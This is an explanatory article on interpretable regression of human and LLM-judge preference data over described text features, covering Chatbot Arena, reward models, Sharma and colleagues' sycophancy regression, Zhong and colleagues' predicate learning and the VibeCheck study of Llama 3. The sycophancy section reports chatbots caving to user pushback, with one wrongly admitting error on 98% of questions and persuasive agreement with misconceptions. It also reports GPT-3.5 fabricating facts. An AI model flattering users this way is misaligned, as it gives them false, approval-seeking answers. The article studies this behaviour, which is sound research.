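# Explaining preferences and model differences by regression on text features described in words

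## How preferences are regressed on described features of text

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn how to respond partly from people's choices between answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score any answer. The scores predict fairly well which of two answers people will choose, but they don't show whether people chose it for its accuracy, its jokes or its bullet points.

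Researchers who want to know why answers were chosen fit a much simpler model to the same choices. They describe properties of text in plain words, such as "uses humour" or "refuses the request", score the answers on them, and use regression to estimate how strongly each property is associated with being chosen. Such a property is called a *feature* (some studies write vibe, principle, trait or attribute), and a yes/no feature, such as "contains code", is a *predicate*. The result is a short list of phrases, each with a weight, which anyone can read and dispute. It is harder to tell how much one can learn from the weights about what people reward, and that depends first on where the choices came from.

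### Where preference data comes from

*Preference data* consists of prompts, two or more candidate responses to each, and a label that marks the preferred response. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) treats each example as drawn in three steps, first a prompt, then responses to it, then a label. Datasets differ in all three, so regression weights fitted on one may not hold on another.

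The best-known source is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a public website where anyone can compare LLMs for free. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted over 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgments. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the count above 3 million.

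Voters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the mean share was 17.1%. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. This is fairly reassuring for regressions on preferences, which mostly use the decisive votes, but it doesn't prove that voters kept weighing tone or formatting the same way.

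Other datasets use paid annotators. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, at £9 an hour for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four answers from a pool of 21 models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a hidden number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Movva and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs by matching the top-ranked answer with the bottom-ranked one.

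PRISM also gives a reason to infer preferences from people's choices by regression instead of relying on what they say they value. Before the conversations, participants rated how important factuality, creativity and other attributes were to them in general. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues allow that the task design or the models on offer may be partly responsible.

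The Stanford Human Preferences dataset derives its labels from Reddit upvotes. Each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. Movva and colleagues keep a pair only if the preferred comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, and they take no more than 1,000 examples from any one forum. An upvote differs from a comparison because the reader who gave it may never have seen the other comment.

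The cheapest preference labels come from an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to pick the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes this as replacing the human probability of a preference with an AI proxy, whose biases then pass into whatever is trained on it. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) lists two well-documented biases: position bias, which favors whichever text comes first (or second) in the prompt, and verbosity bias, which favors the longer text. Researchers also use LLM judges to decide which of two responses has more of a particular feature, such as friendliness, regardless of which is better. Studies of described features rely on judges for this even when the preferences came from people.

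### From preference data to a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model out of a pretrained language model. They remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number *r*. Training then adjusts the whole network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

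$$\Pr(A \text{ is preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Once the reward model fits the data, developers use it to train the chat model. The chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The chat model can therefore learn any trait the labellers favoured, including traits nobody meant to teach it. The same can happen with methods that train the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

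Reward models and readable regressions are closely related. A language model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The inputs are the differences between the two responses' lists. For LLaMA 7B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 unnamed entries. Studies of described features use the same kind of regression, but with ten or thirty inputs, each described by a phrase.

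### The procedure

The studies follow the same four steps. An LLM proposes features from examples, a judge scores every pair on each feature, a regression uses the scores to predict preferences, and the researchers test the predictions on held-out pairs.

To propose features, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) showed GPT-4o small batches of prompts, each with two models' answers, and asked for the axes on which the answers differed. Each axis had a description of its low and high ends, such as "Tone: low, formal; high, friendly". GPT-4o usually produced five to ten axes per batch, and a summary step kept the ones that recurred most. Arnaudo and colleagues had an LLM compare one pair of texts at a time, because an LLM given the whole dataset at once missed some features and ran others together. A second call then merged features that differed only in wording. Other methods start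 with numbers and find the words afterwards. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learned predicates by optimisation, while Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between responses and had an LLM name them.

For each pair of responses, a judge model scores which one shows more of the feature. The score is +1 if response A does, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are about equal or the feature doesn't apply (for example, if neither response contains code). To control for position bias, Dunlap and colleagues ran each judge twice with the order of the responses swapped, and recorded 0 whenever the verdict changed with the order. They used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, and averaged their scores.

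The pipeline in *From Weights to Words* (2026) also swaps the order of the texts, but discards inconsistent verdicts. It collects about 30 comparisons for each text and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, which gives each text a score. Having a judge grade each text from 0 to 5 would take far fewer calls, but its grading standard tends to drift from one text to the next. Arnaudo and colleagues instead correct for position inside the statistical model. If the judge mentions a feature, the probability that it awards the feature to the text shown first is σ(Δ + *b*), where Δ is the true difference between the texts and *b* is the judge's bias toward the first position. The fit estimates *b* from the data, so this bias does not contaminate the scores. Their model also treats the judge's failure to mention a feature as evidence that the two texts differ little on it.

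The regression itself is short. With *k* features,

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_k z_k)$$

where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the scores of response A against response B, the β's are the *coefficients* that the fit has to find, and α absorbs any lean toward A that has nothing to do with the features. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds, the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing.

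The meaning of *y* depends on the question. If *y* = 1 means that A won the vote, the coefficients describe the choices of people or of LLM judges. To study a reward model's preferences, a researcher uses *y* to record either which response the model scored higher or the gap between the two scores. The gap is fitted with ordinary linear regression. If *y* = 1 means that a particular model wrote A, the coefficients describe how two models' writing differs rather than what anyone prefers.

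As an invented example, suppose a fit to preference labels gives "friendlier" a coefficient of 0.4 and "comments more on ethics" a coefficient of −0.6, with α equal to zero. The fit then gives the following predictions.

| Response A, compared with response B | Log-odds | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| friendlier, comments less on ethics | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 73% |
| friendlier, no difference on ethics | 0.4 | 60% |
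| equally friendly, comments less on ethics | 0.6 | 65% |
| friendlier, comments more on ethics | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 45% |

A response that is friendlier and comments less on ethics scores +1 on friendliness and −1 on ethics. The ethics coefficient is also negative, so both features make the response more likely to be preferred. Friendliness alone raises that chance from 50% to 60%, and commenting less on ethics alone raises it to 65%. Together they raise it to 73% rather than 75%, because the effects add in log-odds, not in percentage points.

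Coefficients with the same name can mean different things in different studies. Dunlap and colleagues enter all their features at once, so each coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Movva and colleagues fit one feature at a time, controlling only for the difference in word count. If responses with headings usually have bullet points too, the joint fit splits the effect between the two coefficients, while the separate fits include all of it in both.

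### How the studies measure a fit

The simplest test is the regression's accuracy on held-out pairs, which were not used to fit it. *Preference prediction accuracy* is the share of these pairs for which it correctly predicts the preferred response from the features. *Model-matching accuracy* is the share for which it correctly identifies which model wrote which response. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on balanced pairs. The ceiling for preferences is well below 100% because people disagree. On Community Alignment, the largest dataset that Movva and colleagues used, the best reward model they trained reached 68.7%.

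*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, which depends on a cut-off, usually 50%, AUC depends only on the order of the predictions.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give. If two judges agree on 60% of pairs and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. Dunlap and colleagues drop any feature for which their two judges' kappa is below 0.2, because they consider its wording too vague to apply. Two LLM judges can agree with each other and still interpret a phrase differently from people.

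The *change in win rate* expresses a coefficient in percentage points. It is how much a response's predicted chance of being preferred changes when the response shows more of a feature and other inputs are held fixed. In the example above, a response that is less friendly than its rival has a 40% chance and one that is friendlier has a 60% chance, so the change is 20 points. Movva and colleagues average this difference over a dataset while holding length constant. The change in win rate is easier to compare across studies than a raw coefficient, whose size depends on the scale of the scores.

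### Predicting well and explaining correctly

A list of features can predict preferences well on held-out pairs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC across their datasets of 0.672 for readable features and 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The readable features explain preferences in words, but their lower accuracy is only worth accepting if those explanations are correct.

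A feature's description may not match the number it labels. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), an LLM describes each feature from five example pairs. A second model then uses only that description to pick, in each of 100 further pairs, the response that shows more of the feature. Only descriptions that pass a strict significance test count as interpretable. For a harder test, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a software job around 18 known properties, such as years of experience. They checked separately whether a discovered feature tracked one of these properties and whether its name fitted. They report that the pairwise method recovered every property it was meant to find. Human votes can't be checked this way because the properties behind them aren't known in advance.

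A feature that accurately describes the winning answers may still not be why they were chosen, because a confounder such as factual accuracy can both win votes and make answers seem more engaging. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that VibeCheck can return different features on each run, and two lists may predict about equally well while explaining the preferences differently. The regression can also leave out a feature that matters, a problem that gets less attention. Suppose a feature decides every vote in which the responses differ on it, but they differ on it in only one pair out of a hundred. Omitting it lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, which a test of prediction would hardly detect.

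Whether it matters that a feature caused people's choices, rather than only correlating with them, depends on how the list of features will be used. Someone who wants to rewrite an answer so that more people like it needs to know which features caused the preference. A developer about to train a model on the data has reason to care about features that only correlate with it too, because, as Movva and colleagues observe, a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not it caused anyone's choice. High accuracy on existing pairs should not reassure that developer much. Liu and colleagues stress that training pushes the chat model toward responses that were rare in the original data, where a reward model that fitted the old pairs can fail.

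## From a hand-written feature list to learned predicates

An early regression of this kind came out of research on *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to seek its user's approval in unwanted ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five models had learned from human feedback, so the researchers asked whether the people who gave such feedback had rewarded agreement.

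### Twenty-four questions about each pair

They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Claude 2 brainstormed features that might matter, and the researchers merged those that meant the same thing. The list was therefore not strictly hand-written, but it was final before the regression began. It had 24 features:

- **Content:** truthful, relevant, informative, rigorous, logically sound, supported by references.
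- **Writing:** well written, grammatical, structured, concise, higher reading age.
- **Tone:** authoritative, friendly, polite, empathetic, optimistic, motivating, funny, entertaining, engaging, persuasive.
- **Fit with the user:** matches the user's writing style, agrees with views the user states, agrees with views the user implies.

GPT-4 scored each pair +1, −1 or 0 on every feature. Sharma and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling.

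The regression is the one described above without the constant α, but in a Bayesian version. A Bayesian regression starts from a *prior*, which states how plausible each value of a coefficient is before the data come in, and it returns a range of plausible values for each coefficient. Here the prior was

$$\beta_i \sim \text{Laplace}(0,\ 0.01)$$

This distribution is symmetric around zero, so it favours neither positive nor negative effects. Because it peaks sharply at zero, a feature needs a good deal of evidence to get a sizeable weight.

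On 1,000 held-out pairs, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. Sharma and colleagues compare this with about 72% for a *preference model* (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They took the 72% figure from an earlier paper and did not rerun the model on their pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the comparison can't show which predictor is better. They also chose the width of the prior based on held-out accuracy, which may have slightly inflated the 71.3% figure.

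The 24 phrases still came surprisingly close to matching a large neural network, whereas Movva and colleagues later found a clear gap between readable features and a reward model. The phrases probably did well partly because answering several of the questions nearly amounts to choosing the better response. If GPT-4 finds one response more relevant, truthful, informative and better written, it has nearly judged that response better overall. The 71.3% then partly measures how often GPT-4 and the human annotators agree about quality, which is useful but doesn't explain what quality consisted of.

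When two responses differed on only one feature, that feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24. Small effects can still add up to a confident prediction. For example, a response that is ahead on ten features with coefficients of 0.1 each has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of winning.

### Did people reward agreement?

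Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors of annotators' preferences. The same regression also gave truthful responses an advantage, other things being equal. The result on agreement may mean that annotators liked sycophancy, but there are a few reasons to interpret it with care.

The published effect combines two features, agreement with stated views and agreement with implied views. Their estimated coefficients had a correlation of −0.3, the most negative of any pair of features. The model would fit the data almost as well if one coefficient rose and the other fell, so neither estimate is reliable alone. Combining them is sensible, but it favors agreement in the ranking because its bar adds two coefficients while every other bar shows one.

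Sharma and colleagues then tested how stable the ranking was. They refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and removed features one by one to imitate an unmeasured confounder. Agreement stayed near the top throughout, although authoritativeness ranked higher in some runs.

I am more doubtful that the question itself measures flattery. GPT-4 had to say which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs" of the user.

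When a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, a recipe without meat agrees better with the user's stated preference. Following a reasonable request therefore raises the same score as endorsing a false belief. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that sycophantic responses are hard to tell apart from similar behaviours, and that researchers don't measure whether people perceive them as sycophantic.

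Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreeing with a claim meant endorsing something false. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated different replies to each, including one that agreed persuasively with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

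This is better evidence that people sometimes pick a false but agreeable answer than the coefficient is. However, the researchers had selected each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts because a preference model scored it highly, so these replies were probably more convincing than most in HH-RLHF. The workers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. A later result fits the suspicion that training after the base model plays a part. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected to it, whereas all the models with further training sometimes did.

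### What a fixed list cannot find

The 24 features include nothing about refusals, bullet points, code or emoji. If the annotators disliked refusals, the regression would have attributed that preference to listed features that correlate with answering, such as being informative. Removing listed features one at a time doesn't rule out this error, because an unlisted feature may have a larger effect than any of them.

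*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) tried to estimate how much a list misses. Fifty raters looked at pairs from Chatbot Arena, saw which response had won, and chose a reason from 21 categories. They picked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the list covers most reasons, because the raters were guessing at other people's reasons and could easily find a plausible one on the list. In a more direct comparison, Dunlap and colleagues found that their discovered features were better than a predefined list at identifying which model wrote a response, in every category they tried.

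A fixed list lets researchers compare coefficients across datasets, and they can't tailor it to the votes if they write it before seeing them. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) still uses a fixed list of 12 attributes to predict human choices on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. But researchers who don't already suspect the right feature need a method that can propose it.

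### Learning the phrases along with the weights

Methods for learning predicates began with the more general problem of describing how two collections of text differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to propose descriptions from a few samples and a second model to check them on many more. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) let the user specify what sort of difference to look for.

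Both systems checked each description separately. *Explaining Datasets in Words*, the 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues, instead fits several predicates together inside one statistical model. Its basic ingredient is the *denotation* of a predicate φ, a function that turns the phrase into a number:

$$[\![\phi]\!](x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi \text{ is true of the text } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

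For example, "discusses the U.S. Election" has the value 1 on a question about whether Georgia is a swing state this year, even though the question never mentions an election. A language model supplies the value by reading the text and the predicate. The same ingredient works in models that cluster texts or follow them over time, but the one that matters for preferences is the classification model. With *K* predicates, it gives the probability that text *x* belongs to class *c* as

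$$\Pr(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ck}\,[\![\phi_k]\!](x)\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{c'k}\,[\![\phi_k]\!](x)\right)}$$

Each class has its own weight for each predicate, and the class with the largest total is the most probable. With two classes this is ordinary logistic regression, and a predicate's coefficient is the difference between its two weights.

The method has to find both the predicates and their weights. Finding weights for known predicates is routine, but predicates are phrases, and a phrase can't be adjusted in small steps to improve the fit. Zhong and colleagues therefore temporarily replace each predicate with a direction in the space of *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The dot product of the direction and a text's embedding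 replaces the predicate's value of 0 or 1 for that text. Gradient descent can then adjust the direction in small steps.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. It starts with *K* directions, copied from the embeddings of randomly chosen texts.
2. It fits the weights while holding the directions fixed, then improves the directions while holding the weights fixed. It does this ten times.
3. For each direction, it sorts a sample of texts by their dot product with it and shows the sorted list to a language model. The language model suggests predicates that would explain which texts come late in the list. The algorithm prefers the suggestions whose denotations correlate most strongly with the dot products, and the best one becomes the first version of the predicate.
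4. It sets each predicate to zero in turn to see how much the fit suffers, and picks the one whose loss matters least. It learns a new direction for that slot while the other predicates keep their wording, and has the language model describe it. The old predicate competes with up to five new candidates, and the one that gives the best fit takes the slot.

The algorithm then refits the weights and repeats step 4, ten times in the main experiments. A replacement can't make the fit to the training data worse, because the old predicate stays among the candidates. Later steps depend on what the other predicates already explain. If one of them covers sport, another about football will add little and is likely to be replaced next.

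### Recovering predicates that are already known

Zhong and colleagues built a dataset with known answers to test whether the algorithm finds the right phrases. They took 5,000 *New York Times* articles, translated some of them, and sorted them into 20 classes. Each class was defined by a topic, a location and a language, for example articles about sport, set in Japan and written in English. The algorithm received the texts and the class labels, and had to recover the underlying predicates.

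The score for each true predicate is an F1, which combines the share of texts marked by the learned predicate that have the true property with the share of texts with that property that it marks. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 separately rated how close the learned wording was to the true wording, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

| Method | F1 | Similarity of wording |
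|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Without relaxation: candidates chosen at random instead of by their match to a direction | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Without refinement: stops after the first wording | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Plain prompting: a language model proposes predicates from samples | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Most of the gain comes from going back and replacing weak predicates. Using a direction to choose candidates adds only 0.05 on this task. Whether the embeddings captured which texts were similar made little difference here, but a large difference on the clustering tasks.

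An F1 of 0.73 is good, but some explanations could still be wrong, and the test conditions were favorable. Topic, place and language fully determined the classes, whereas people's votes are noisy and may depend on properties that are harder to judge, such as charm. However, the benchmark used GPT-3.5 and a small open model, while the applications to real data used stronger models.

In a clustering example from the same study, the true predicate was "athlete", but the algorithm learned "sports". GPT-4 rated the wording as only related, yet the two predicates marked almost the same articles, with an F1 of 0.98. Better models won't remove this problem, because when two phrases are true of the same texts, the data provide no basis for choosing between them. The reader sees whichever phrase the language model chose.

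### Where Llama 3 beat Claude 3 Opus

Zhong and colleagues then applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a rating similar to that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They wanted to know whether the two models were equally good at everything. They obtained user prompts from the Arena's maintainers, set *y* to 1 for each prompt where the voter preferred Llama's response and 0 otherwise, and had the algorithm find three predicates.

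Llama did better when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The Arena's maintainers had reached a similar conclusion by hand, which gives the method some support. That support is limited because Zhong and colleagues report the direction of each effect but not its size or the accuracy of the fit on held-out votes.

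Two of the three predicates also overlap, because many prompts with code are technical questions. This redundancy wastes one of the regression's very few slots and makes the coefficients of the overlapping predicates hard to interpret separately. Zhong and colleagues list redundancy among the main weaknesses of their method and suggest having a language model compare the predicates and remove near-duplicates.

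The other main weakness is the amount of computation, because a language model has to judge every candidate predicate on every text. To cluster 1,024 chatbot queries, the algorithm tried about 100 predicates, which took roughly 100,000 calls to a language model. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) outlines a later procedure that selects features before describing them in words. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a few active units, a regression picks the units that best predict the label, and a language model describes only those.

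### Features of prompts and features of responses

Unlike Sharma and colleagues' features, the Arena predicates, such as "contains code snippets", describe the user's prompt. Both models answered the same prompt, so a predicate has the same value for both responses and would drop out of a regression on the differences between response A and response B. It can predict the outcome here only because *y* records whether Llama won, rather than whether the first response did.

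Such a predicate describes where a model wins, but not what people liked in its answers. Llama might have lost on code because its programs failed, because Claude explained them better, or because programmers disliked its chatty tone. All three would produce the same predicate with the same weight. The difference may not matter to a programmer choosing between the two models, but it would matter a lot to a developer trying to improve Llama, since each cause needs a different fix.

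The problems that Zhong and colleagues assembled in 2023 already included both kinds of comparison. Some involved comparing texts written by two different language models, and others involved comparing the inputs a model got right with those it got wrong.

Response features have the opposite limitation. Sharma and colleagues' regression gives "funny" one coefficient for all conversations, which averages over people who wanted a joke and people who wanted a bug fixed. A regression can combine the two kinds by letting a prompt predicate change the weight of a response feature:

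$$\text{log-odds that A wins} = \left(\beta + \gamma\,[\![\phi]\!](x)\right) z$$

Here *z* indicates which response is funnier, and φ indicates whether the prompt contains code snippets. The weight on humour is β for prompts without code and β + γ for prompts with it. A negative γ would mean that humour helps less when the prompt contains code. Both kinds of feature are needed to show this.

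## Why Arena users liked Llama 3: the VibeCheck study

The predicates that Zhong and colleagues learned show which prompts Llama 3 beat Claude 3 Opus on, but not what voters liked about its answers. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, and Arena voters soon rated the 70-billion-parameter version, Llama-3-70b, about as highly as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. This was puzzling because both of those models beat it on traditional benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

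LMSYS, which ran the Arena, looked for an explanation in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024). Excluding ties, Llama won 51.3% of its votes against Claude 3 Opus and 47.7% against GPT-4-Turbo. Removing duplicate prompts hardly changed these figures, and very active voters didn't skew Llama's win rate either. The type of prompt mattered much more. GPT-4-Turbo counted how many of seven signs of difficulty each prompt showed, such as asking for a specific output or needing specialist knowledge. As the count rose, Llama's win rate against the top three models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s. On open-ended creative prompts, its win rate was around 60%.

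LMSYS also noticed that Llama's answers sounded cheerful. To measure this, the analysts checked each answer for exclamation marks and had GPT-3.5 rate it from 1 to 5 for positivity, friendliness and conversational tone. Llama usually scored higher than its opponents. All these traits were more common in the battles it won than in the ones it lost, but the difference was small, especially for positivity and friendliness. The analysts had chosen the traits after reading some of the answers, so they could easily have overlooked others. Two of the analysts, Lisa Dunlap and Joseph Gonzalez, then worked on VibeCheck, which searches for such traits automatically.

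### How VibeCheck finds and filters features

In each round, GPT-4o proposes axes from 20 pairs of answers, in batches of five. Software groups axes with similar embeddings, and GPT-4o merges those that would give a user the same information. GPT-4o is also instructed to avoid vague axes such as "content quality", because it is unclear what counts as high quality. This makes the features more informative than broad ones such as "well written" on Sharma and colleagues' list.

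GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b then judge the pairs on each remaining feature, and VibeCheck averages their scores and rounds halves away from zero. An answer therefore gets the feature if one judge picks it and the other calls a tie, and the score is 0 if the judges pick different answers. On the Arena data, Llama-3-70b is judging its own answers. This is less worrying when it judges which answer is friendlier than when it judges which is better, and the kappa cut-off of 0.2 removes features on which the two judges agree too little.

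A feature also has to distinguish the two models. Dunlap and colleagues measure this with a *separability score*:

$$\text{sep}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p,\, o_A^p,\, o_B^p)$$

Here *D* is the set of prompts, and $o_A^p$ and $o_B^p$ are the answers of models A and B to prompt *p*. The function ν is the usual score of +1, −1 or 0, but A and B are now fixed models rather than the answers shown first and second. If Llama's answer is friendlier in 45% of pairs, the other model's is friendlier in 15%, and the rest are ties, the separability of friendliness is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

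VibeCheck drops features with a separability score below 0.05. This cut-off must apply to the absolute value, since the published lists include negative scores, which mean that B shows more of the feature.

Because the separability score is an average, differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose each model is clearly more accurate than the other on 30% of prompts, and voters pick the more accurate answer each time. Accuracy would then decide 60% of the votes, but its separability would be zero and VibeCheck would discard it.

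In the next round, a logistic regression uses the surviving features to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o reads pairs that the regression got wrong, along with the current list of features, and proposes new ones that the list doesn't cover. Most experiments used three rounds, and Dunlap and colleagues found that new features helped little after three to five.

VibeCheck selects its final features with least-angle regression, which adds features to a model gradually according to how much they help. It keeps the ten that best predict authorship. Two logistic regressions then use these ten, one to identify the author and the other to predict the preference.

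No step of the search uses the votes. Dunlap and colleagues want features to be "user-aligned", meaning that they predict preferences, but they assume this holds because they asked GPT-4o for differences that people would find informative. The search produces a list of ways two models write differently, some of which may matter to voters. It also covers only 60 pairs, in three rounds of 20, so a trait that appears in one pair out of a hundred has less than an even chance of turning up.

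### A check against human readers

To test whether VibeCheck finds the differences that people find, Dunlap and colleagues ran it on the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, which contains answers by people and by GPT-3.5 to the same questions. The researchers who built the corpus had recruited 200 annotators to look at 100 to 200 questions with their answers and describe how the human answers differed from GPT-3.5's.

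VibeCheck recovered most of the differences on the annotators' list. People wrote more casually, cited more sources, told personal anecdotes and expressed more emotion, while GPT-3.5 wrote longer, better organised and more cautious answers. Some matches are loose. For example, Dunlap and colleagues pair "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the annotators' finding that GPT refuses questions outside its knowledge. Three of VibeCheck's ten features (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) match a single annotator finding about length and detail.

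VibeCheck missed two of the annotators' findings. One was that GPT-3.5 sometimes fabricates facts. The other was that it takes questions literally, while people address other sides of a question and infer what the asker meant. The full output contains an axis about staying strictly on topic, which is close to the second finding, but it describes the human habit as adding irrelevant context. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both misses to GPT-4o, the model that proposes the axes, because the findings concern weaknesses of GPT models.

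Fabrication is the more serious omission for a study of preferences, because a voter who spots an invented fact has a good reason to choose the other answer. Spotting one requires knowing the facts, whereas VibeCheck most easily finds features that are visible on the page, such as tone, length and formatting.

### Identifying the author and predicting the vote

For the Arena study, Dunlap and colleagues combined Llama-3-70b's battles against GPT-4 with those against Claude 3 Opus. They used 839 pairs to fit the regressions and another 839 to test them. They also used GPT-4o-mini to pick out two groups of prompts for separate analysis. The STEM group included coding, and the writing group included humanities questions and general chat.

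As a baseline, VibeCheck asked GPT-4o for ten common ways language models differ, without showing it any of the data. It returned assertiveness, detail, formality, emotional tone, creativity, explicitness, humour, engagement, logical rigour and conciseness.

| Features | Prompts | Author identified | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | all | 68.68% | 60.00% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | all | 80.34% | 59.34% |
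| Predefined list | all | 72.10% | 61.11% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | STEM | 68.71% | 57.31% |
| Predefined list | STEM | 65.94% | 58.38% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | writing | 77.19% | 62.04% |
| Predefined list | writing | 75.00% | 59.49% |

Discovering features clearly helped to identify which model wrote each response. On the full set of prompts, VibeCheck beat the predefined list by eight percentage points, too large a lead to attribute to chance with 839 test pairs. Its leads of two or three points on STEM and writing prompts are weak evidence, because those test sets had only 347 and 277 pairs.

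The predefined list predicted users' votes slightly better than VibeCheck overall and on STEM prompts, though, and VibeCheck did better only on writing prompts. All these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. However, Dunlap and colleagues say in their introduction that VibeCheck "outperforms a predefined list of vibes in predicting user preferences" and give its accuracy as 61%. Their table shows 59.34% for VibeCheck and 61.11% for the predefined list. The table's caption describes the two as similar, which is a fairer summary. Dunlap (2026) repeats both the claim and the table in her doctoral dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?*

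The two extra rounds of VibeCheck raised its accuracy at predicting authorship by almost 12 points but barely changed its accuracy at predicting votes. This is unsurprising, because the search was guided by mistakes about authorship. It found more of Llama's habits, but not necessarily ones related to people's preferences. A search guided by mispredicted votes might have found more useful features for predicting votes.

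### The traits that went with winning

Compared with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Llama used more bold and italic type, more formatting in general, more examples and more humour. It commented much less on ethics and engaged more readily with sensitive topics. It used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. The judges agreed fairly well on most of these features, with a kappa of 0.64 for bold and italics and 0.62 for humour, but only 0.32 for personal pronouns.

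In the preference regression, humour, formatting, typographic emphasis and examples had positive coefficients, and commenting on ethics had a negative one. All five results favour Llama. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the correlation between these traits and preference can explain some of the gap between Llama's rank on the Arena and its performance relative to GPT-4 elsewhere.

How much of the gap a feature could explain depends on both its coefficient and its separability. Humour might matter a lot to voters and still do little for Llama if its rivals joked just as often. Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly how much a feature adds to Llama's log-odds of winning an average battle. In VibeCheck's charts, no coefficient for all prompts is larger than 0.5 and no separability is larger than 0.4, so the product is at most 0.2, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to 55%. Several traits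 together could do more, and even five percentage points would matter on a leaderboard where the top models are nearly level. But no single trait made Llama popular, which fits the small differences that LMSYS found for friendliness.

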